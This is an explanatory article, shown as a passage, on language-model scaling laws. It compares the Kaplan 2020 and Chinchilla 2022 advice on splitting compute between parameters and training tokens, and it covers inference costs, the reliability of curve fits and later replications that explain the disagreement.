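# Scaling laws after Kaplan and Chinchilla: how to split compute between model size, training data and inference

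## Loss, parameters, tokens and the arithmetic of compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a language model's error falls as the model grows, trains on more text or uses more computing power. Developers use these formulas to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models of different sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models. The best-known dispute is over how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, advised putting most of any extra budget into size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, advised splitting it about evenly, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the advice. The cost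 of running a model after training, and the newer practice of using more computation on each answer, have since complicated the question.

### Tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which becomes seven tokens, including "Lei" and "den" for the town's name. The text that Kaplan and colleagues collected contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

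Training needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token at every position. The training program runs the model on a passage and measures how badly it predicted each token. It then works backward through the network to find how each adjustable number contributed to the error, and changes those numbers slightly to reduce it. One full pass over a data set is an epoch. D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, and the number of epochs can differ widely between sources in the same run. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and about an eighth of a pass over the GitHub code in its data.

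The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a whole text, it is the average over tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. A test containing one of each would give an average loss of 1.67. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 5.3, which is roughly what a model would score if it always spread its probability equally over five tokens. Both loss and perplexity depend on the tokenizer, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing perplexities between models that share one.

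No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that even an ideal predictor would have is called the irreducible loss, E. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 for their data by fitting a curve, and no trained model has reached it. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely options at each token.

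Loss is also only an indirect measure of what users want. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of practical tasks improved reliably with scale. It also cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data. Loss is therefore worth studying, but comparing the losses of models trained on different data may mislead.

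### Parameters and the 6ND rule

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, most parameters sit in large matrices, which hold roughly 12nd² parameters in a model with n layers of width d. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted it. The choice hardly matters at 70 billion parameters, but in a model with eight layers of width 512 and the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, the matrices hold about 25 million parameters and the embedding table another 26 million.

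A dense model uses every parameter in those matrices to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has several alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a routing step picks a few of them (typically two) for each token. Compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, the ones that any single token uses, and the total parameter count can be many times larger.

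Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The standard estimate for training a dense model is C ≈ 6ND, and it follows from how matrix multiplication works. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product goes into a running sum, so the forward pass costs two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass needs two results from every matrix. One is how the loss would change if the parameters changed, which determines the update. The other is how the loss would change if the matrix's inputs changed, which the calculation needs in order to continue to earlier layers. Each takes as much work as the forward pass, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

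6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, or 140 billion for a model of Chinchilla's size. Inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

The 6ND shortcut is accurate for ordinary training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The shortcut is less accurate for long texts because it ignores most of the computation in attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, estimates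 that attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic once the text is about eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that 6ND may fail for models with contexts of 128,000 to a million tokens. 6ND also omits recomputation. Training software discards many of the intermediate results needed for the backward pass and computes them again, because storing them all would take too much memory (84 terabytes in one of the guide's examples).

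The 2N rule leaves out more, because operations are often not what limits generation. The model produces one token at a time, and for each step the chips must fetch all the parameters from memory, whether they are serving one user or a hundred. *All About Transformer Inference*, in the guide How To Scale Your Model, estimates that memory speed limits a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips to about 200 tokens a second for a single request. At 2N operations per token, that uses roughly 0.3% of the arithmetic the chips can do. Handling eight requests together raises the total to about 660 tokens a second, but each request needs its own store of intermediate results (the key-value cache), which takes 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model itself. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, therefore models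 the price of a token from memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency as well as arithmetic. The 2N rule is sound as a count of operations, but two services with the same count can differ a lot in price.

### Reading a power law

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−α), where α is the exponent. Each time x doubles, y shrinks by the same factor, 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − α·log x, so the points fall on a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

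The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for model size when data is plentiful, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^(−0.076) = 0.95). Ten times as many parameters cut it by 16%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many, if the trend held that far. A 5% cut is a bigger improvement than it sounds, though, because from a loss of 3 it lowers perplexity from 20 to about 17.

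Exponents from different formulas do not compare directly. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no floor and would eventually take the loss to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A and B are constants, and they found α = 0.34. That looks far steeper than 0.076, but it applies only to the middle term, the part of the loss that comes from limited model size. Doubling N removes 21% of that term and leaves the other two alone. On logarithmic axes the total loss bends toward E instead of running straight, and a mistake about E distorts the exponents, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

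### Dividing a fixed budget

With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, since D = C/6N. Doubling the model halves the tokens, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio, D/N, falls to a quarter. For Chinchilla's budget the options look like this:

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Operations per generated token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
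| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 5 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |

Every row uses the same amount of training compute. A plot of final loss against model size for such a set of runs is called an IsoFLOP curve. It is usually U-shaped, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones are trained on too few tokens. The compute-optimal model is at the minimum, and the allocation question is where that minimum lies and how it moves as C grows.

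As the last column of the table shows, a 35-billion-parameter model uses half as much compute per generated token as a 70-billion-parameter one. A developer with many users may therefore prefer the smaller model and train it on more tokens than is compute-optimal, which is called over-training.

### Compute spent on answers

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the compute a trained model uses to answer. A developer can increase it without changing the parameters, by having the model write longer reasoning or by sampling many attempts at the same problem. By the 2N rule, a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each from a 70-billion-parameter model require 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a thousand times as many as one answer of 1,000 tokens.

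Making many attempts at a problem helps only if a verifier, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a trained scoring model, can pick out a correct one. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not a verifier can pick it out. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results) to write out their working at length before they answer.

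People often call inference-time compute the "third axis" of scaling, which commonly means either third after parameters and data or third after pretraining (the next-token stage) and reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses the first meaning, dividing a budget among parameters, training data and inference tokens. Briski's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, written for NVIDIA, comes close to the second, listing pretraining, post-training and test-time scaling. The difference matters when accounting for compute, because reinforcement learning has its own axis only in the list of stages. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) instead uses the phrase for feedback from outside tools, which it treats as the third axis within test-time compute, after longer reasoning and repeated sampling.

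### When a fitted curve counts as a scaling law

Almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough range, so a useful scaling law must be fitted to runs that span a wide range of scales. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Much of the literature relies on smaller experiments. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only 13 of 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50.

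The form should also stay the same whichever runs go into the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of their best runs led to different projections, so the best models at large budgets might be even smaller than they recommended. Poor tuning can hide a law altogether. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter settings (such as learning rate) they tried at each size. They could not recover a law with 4 or 16 settings, got a rough one with 64, and needed 256 for an accurate one.

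A good fit to existing runs is weak evidence about larger ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic data set on which two curves came within 1% of the best possible fitting error. When extrapolated to 300 times the fitted range, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute they implied for reaching the same loss. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard Chinchilla procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the procedure doesn't reach the best possible fit, and 300-fold is a long way to extrapolate. Even so, a single fitted curve can greatly understate the uncertainty.

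The remedy is to leave some runs out of the fit and predict them, ideally runs at the scale the decision concerns. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) ranks competing formulas by their error on held-out points. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) applies the same test to reinforcement learning, fitting the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a 16,000-GPU-hour run and predicting the rest. This is a fairly easy test because it extrapolates over only one doubling of compute.

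A scaling law also needs a known range of validity. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a projection stays accurate. If the prediction errors form a pattern instead of scattering, the formula is probably missing something, such as a change in the data or a new regime at larger scale. Many results on inference-time compute are reported as accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of compute must eventually bend. A study that does not report where it bends gives an incomplete law.

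## The two original training studies

### The first set of laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained their models on WebText2, about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link had earned at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval. The team held back 660 million of the 22.9 billion tokens for testing. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps, or updates of the parameters. Each step used a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a full run processed about 131 billion tokens, roughly six passes over the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Most runs shared this batch size and schedule.

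The team first checked whether a model's shape matters, and found that it hardly does. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. This is why a single number, N, can stand for the whole architecture. They then fitted a separate law for each resource, in each case making sure that the other two were not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

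L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N excludes embeddings, and C is in petaflop-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the law in N, the team trained models of many sizes until they had almost stopped improving. For the law in D, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the data and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. The law in C uses the best model size for each compute budget. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

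A developer who changes model size and data together needs a joint formula. Kaplan and colleagues used

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

and fitted α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the law for N comes back. With an unlimited model the first term vanishes and leaves the law for D. If the model grows while the data stays the same, the loss levels off, because the model overfits: it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. The size of this penalty depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid it. A model of a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which is all of WebText2. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, where one pass over the data took only 40 steps.

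### How to spend a budget, according to Kaplan and colleagues

The joint formula describes models that train until they stop improving, which is not the cheapest way to reach a given loss. To find the cheapest way, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the learning curves themselves:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size, and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would eventually reach, and the second is the extra loss that further training would remove. Larger models reach any given loss in fewer steps and with fewer tokens. The most compute-efficient approach is therefore to train a large model and stop when its loss is about 10% above its eventual value (the ratio of the two exponents, 0.077/0.76). Compared with stopping at 2% above, which the paper took to be common practice, this reached the same loss with 2.7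 times the parameters, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute.

Before they could turn this into a rule for model size, they had to correct for the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but past a certain point, the critical batch size, the added accuracy is hardly worth the added tokens. The team measured this point and found that it depends on the loss:

B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens

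At a loss of 6 this is about 40,000 tokens, and at a loss of 3 about 1.1 million. The standard batch held 524,288 tokens, far too many for the small models, which finish at high losses. Kaplan and colleagues estimated what each run would have cost with a very small batch, B being the batch it actually used:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

The correction divides the compute by 14 at a loss of 6, but by only 1.5 at a loss of 3. Because small budgets shrink most, the same growth in model size covers a wider range of compute, and the slope falls. The original paper shows the uncorrected slope only in a plot. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, give it as N ∝ C^0.88. The correction lowers it to N ∝ C^0.73.

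This large adjustment rests on a fitted formula instead of new runs with better batch sizes. Kaplan and colleagues explained that the right batch size depends on the loss a run is meant to reach, and so is "a moving target". They also derived the exponent a second way, by minimising the learning-curve formula at fixed compute, and got 0.71. The agreement suggests the algebra is right, but both figures come from the same runs and batch correction.

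If model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, training data D grows only as C^0.27. Almost all of the growth in data comes from larger batches (C^0.24), and the number of training steps barely increases (C^0.03). With a billion times more compute, the optimal model would be nearly four million times larger but trained on only about 270 times more data. Kaplan et al. wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They added that the optimum is broad, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. They also noted that a smaller model is useful once inference compute counts.

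### The contradiction in the 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their rule, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.050) = 0.89. But the same rule less than doubles the data, which, by the law for D, reduces the lowest loss a model of any size can reach by only about 6%. At the scales they tested, this limit was well below the predicted losses. The predicted loss falls faster than the limit, however, so the two must eventually meet. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts losses that are impossible under the data law.

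Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Their safest conclusion was that the laws break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a value of 1.69 for E, but the close match means little because the two teams used different text and tokenizers.

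Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* showed that changing the exponent for optimal model size by just 5% changed its projections substantially. The paper also raised the possibility that the balance between model and data would eventually change, with overfitting determining how fast data must grow, so the advice to favour size might not hold indefinitely. The predicted crossing point, at a trillion parameters, was hundreds of times beyond the largest model in the original 2020 study, but by 2021 a training run had used about 6,700 petaflop-days, which is within the stated uncertainty for the crossing.

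### Bigger models on the same 300 billion tokens

That run produced DeepMind's Gopher, which, like other large models of the period, was big for the amount of text it was trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on 1.7. According to Porian and colleagues, the 2020 scaling law influenced the sizes chosen for GPT-3 and several later models.

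Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, did much the same with Gopher. They trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Gopher itself, the largest, got just over one token per parameter. They had more text available, since the 300 billion tokens were 12.8% of their data set, MassiveText. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had even fewer tokens per parameter, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens.

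Holding the data fixed while the model grows is a cruder policy than the one Kaplan and colleagues recommended, though it also favors model size over data. Comparing models that were all trained on 300 billion tokens can show that larger ones perform better, but not whether a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better still with the same compute.

### Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates

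To fill that gap, Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of MassiveText. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained each model for several planned lengths and matched the decay of the learning rate to each length. They did this because a loss measured partway through a long run, while the learning rate is still high, is worse than the loss of a run planned to end at that point. When the schedule ran more than 25% beyond the actual end of training, the final loss was clearly worse. They suspected that the 2020 study's use of a single schedule had helped bias its result toward large models, but later researchers attributed most of the disagreement to other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues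 then estimated the optimal split in three ways.

**The envelope of the training curves.** For each model size up to 10 billion parameters, the team ran four schedules, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. They smoothed each loss curve and plotted it against the compute used so far. The lowest loss at each compute budget forms an envelope. The team read off the best model size and token count at 1,500 budgets and fitted a power law to each, with an exponent of 0.50 in both cases. All the points on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, which fits the idea that a model does best when its schedule matches its training length.

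**IsoFLOP curves.** The team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens, and recorded only the final losses. Loss was lowest at an intermediate model size at every budget. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find this minimum, then fitted a power law to the nine minima, which gave an exponent of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This method uses fewer data points than the envelope, but each comes from a finished run. It also needs no formula for how loss depends on N and D. The team repeated it on two other data sets, and the exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

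**A parametric fit.** Finally, the team pooled the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted their three-term formula for the loss. They chose its five constants to minimise the error in the logarithm of the loss, using a measure of error (the Huber loss) that limits the influence of outliers. The result was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

which implies an exponent of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. This is the weakest of the three estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the fitting program had stopped too early.

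The table compares the two studies at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The 2020 figures come from applying Kaplan and colleagues' formula to that budget at the critical batch size.

| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best N for Gopher's budget | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 formula | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 485 billion | about 0.2 trillion |
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
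| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |

By the 2020 formula, then, Gopher was too small. By all three of the newer estimates it was at least four times too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues called their three results comparable, and they are when set against Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, but they diverge when extrapolated to larger models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the envelope method implies 21 trillion training tokens, the IsoFLOP curves 27 trillion and the parametric fit 94 trillion. The familiar figure of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first two methods.

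### Where the optimum comes from

The exponents of the parametric fit follow from its formula by a short calculation, which Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also set out. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The middle term falls as the model grows, and the last term rises because the model sees fewer tokens. At the minimum the slope is zero:

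−αA/N^(α+1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the size term by α percent, and the smaller dataset raises the data term by β percent. The condition means that these two changes cancel out at the optimum, so no small shift in either direction lowers the loss.

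Solving for N and D gives the split at any budget:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

When α equals β, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio is the same at every budget. That ratio equals (B/A)^(1/α), so a value of 20 has to come from the measured constants. When α and β differ, the resource with the smaller exponent has to grow faster, because each doubling of it shrinks its term in the loss by a smaller fraction. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, β is smaller than α, so tokens grow a little faster than parameters.

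With the unrounded exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the source files of the paper (α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849), β/(α+β) is 0.46 and G is 1.30. For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and the formula gives N ≈ 40 billion and D ≈ 2.4 trillion. The same constants also give the loss to expect from other ways of spending roughly that budget:

| Allocation | N | D | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
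| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of the fit | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| 2020 formula | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.044 | 0.248 | 1.986 |

Gopher's extra parameters bring its size term well below Chinchilla's, but its smaller training set raises its data term by more than twice as much. The table also shows that predicted loss changes little near the optimum. Models of 40 and 70 billion parameters differ by only 0.003 in predicted loss, while Kaplan and colleagues had found that changing the random starting point of a run moves the loss by about 0.02. Missing the optimal model size by a factor of two therefore raises the loss very little, while missing it by a factor of seven raises it a good deal more.

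### Ten times more compute

According to Hoffmann and colleagues' summary of the 2020 rule, a tenfold increase in compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and multiply the number of training tokens by 1.8. Equal scaling multiplies both by about 3.2, the square root of ten. After a hundredfold increase, the 2020 rule gives a model about 30 times larger trained on three to four times as much text, while equal scaling gives ten times as much of each. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the ratio of tokens to parameters by about two thirds under the 2020 rule and leaves it unchanged under equal scaling.

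In practice, this meant in 2022 that large models needed much more training text. By the envelope estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 had received, which would take 3.85 × 10²⁴ operations. A trillion-parameter model would be optimal only with more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two rules at a modest budget of 10²¹ operations. The 2020 formula gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model had the lower final loss.

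### Chinchilla against Gopher

For the large test, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget and chose a model size at the upper end of their estimated range. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The two compute budgets are only approximately equal. 6ND gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, while more complete counts give 5.8 or 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher.

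Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every benchmark. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied language and reasoning tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. On reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese high-school students, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%. The gaps were smaller in common-sense reasoning, and the two models tied at 81.8% on PIQA, a test about everyday physical situations.

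Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla's training data, about four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test passages. Chinchilla needs about a quarter of Gopher's compute to generate each token.

Some of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher came from changes other than the new split. Chinchilla used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), stored a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's optimizer set-up was clearly better than Gopher's. The comparison between the two models therefore combines the effects of more data and better training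 methods, and nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model with the newer methods to separate them. The smaller comparison at 10²¹ operations avoids this problem, but it used only about one six-hundredth of the compute.

The large test also does not settle the exact exponent. It is good evidence that 280 billion parameters was far too many for that budget, and therefore that the field had been training oversized models. But any rule that recommended between 40 and 100 billion parameters would have led to a similar improvement, because the loss changes little across that range. The evidence for 0.50 over 0.46 or 0.55 comes from the small runs. The largest IsoFLOP budget was about 1/190 of Gopher's, so even the recommendation for Chinchilla was a long extrapolation.

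Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. The curvature at high compute also meant that even their recommended model sizes might be too large. Their training runs used less than one epoch of data, so the fits do not cover heavy repetition. This limitation matters more for their advice than for Kaplan's 2020 advice, because the amount of text their rule requires grows much faster with compute.

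In the conference version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues added a comparison with PaLM, a Google model that appeared at about the same time. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Chinchilla but used about five times as much compute.

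## Replications and re-analyses that explain the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained much of the gap between their exponent for model size, about 0.5, and the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. The 2020 runs all used the same decay schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, which made short runs look less effective than they were. If this mainly affected small compute budgets, the best models for those budgets would seem to be smaller and need more tokens than they really do, and the best model size would then seem to grow too fast with compute.

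The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was incomplete. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. In 2024 two teams tested whether it does, one mainly by training models and the other mainly by algebra. Both found that the schedule's decay explains little of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results.

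### Removing the differences one at a time

Porian and colleagues first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected the method step by step until they reached Chinchilla's result. They made over 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two data sets: OpenWebText2, which resembles the text in the 2020 study, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages closer to Chinchilla's training data. For each of a series of compute budgets, up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, they estimated the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes. They kept each correction when they added the next, except that the last step went back to a constant learning rate.

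| Step | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

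The starting exponents are close to 0.88, the value in the 2020 study before its correction for batch size. The two data sets give nearly the same exponent at every step, so the difference in training text probably explains little of the original disagreement.

A language model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This matrix multiplication uses compute, but Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count, perhaps because the layer shared its parameters with the embedding table. Leaving it out lowers the compute count by 94% for the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained and by 8% for the largest.

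Undercounting N by a larger factor in small models than in large ones steepens the measured slope. Because C = 6ND, the undercount shrinks measured compute by the same factor as N. Suppose the best model size really grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, an exponent of 1/2. If the count misses nine tenths of the smaller model's parameters and none of the larger one's, model size appears to grow 100-fold while compute appears to grow 1,000-fold, and the exponent becomes 2/3.

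Kaplan and colleagues used a learning-rate warmup, raising the rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is a small part of a 131-billion-token run, but at small budgets the best stopping point came before the end of the warmup or soon after it. Small models had to train for longer than they should have needed to, to get past the warmup. Small budgets therefore seemed to need many tokens, so the best token count seemed to rise only slowly as budgets grew, and most of the extra compute seemed to belong in model size. Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup last as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the best runs were then at least five times as long as their warmup.

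The 2020 learning-rate schedule was almost constant in practice. Its cosine decay was planned for 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs at these budgets used more than 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Porian and colleagues replaced it with a separate schedule for every combination of model and budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. This roughly doubled the compute needed for the experiment and moved the exponent by only 0.03.

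With a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred optimizer updates. The team searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the trends to larger ones. The resulting batch sizes ranged from 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for the smallest model to 640 for the largest. At small batch sizes, they also had to raise the optimizer setting β₂ (unrelated to the exponent β) so that the optimizer averaged over more of its recent updates.

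The last step is the strongest evidence against the schedule explanation. The exponent was still 0.571 with matched decay and no tuning, and it was 0.497 with tuning and no decay at all, so decay was neither sufficient nor necessary to reproduce Chinchilla's result. The drop from 0.602 to 0.497 is the best measure of what tuning contributed, because neither of those experiments had any real decay. Decay is still worth using because it lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets, but it had little effect on which model size was best.

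Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right to attribute the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule if "schedule" includes the warmup, which moved the exponent by 0.10. Porian and colleagues took the hypothesis to be about decay because the experiment Hoffmann and colleagues cited for it varied only the decay.

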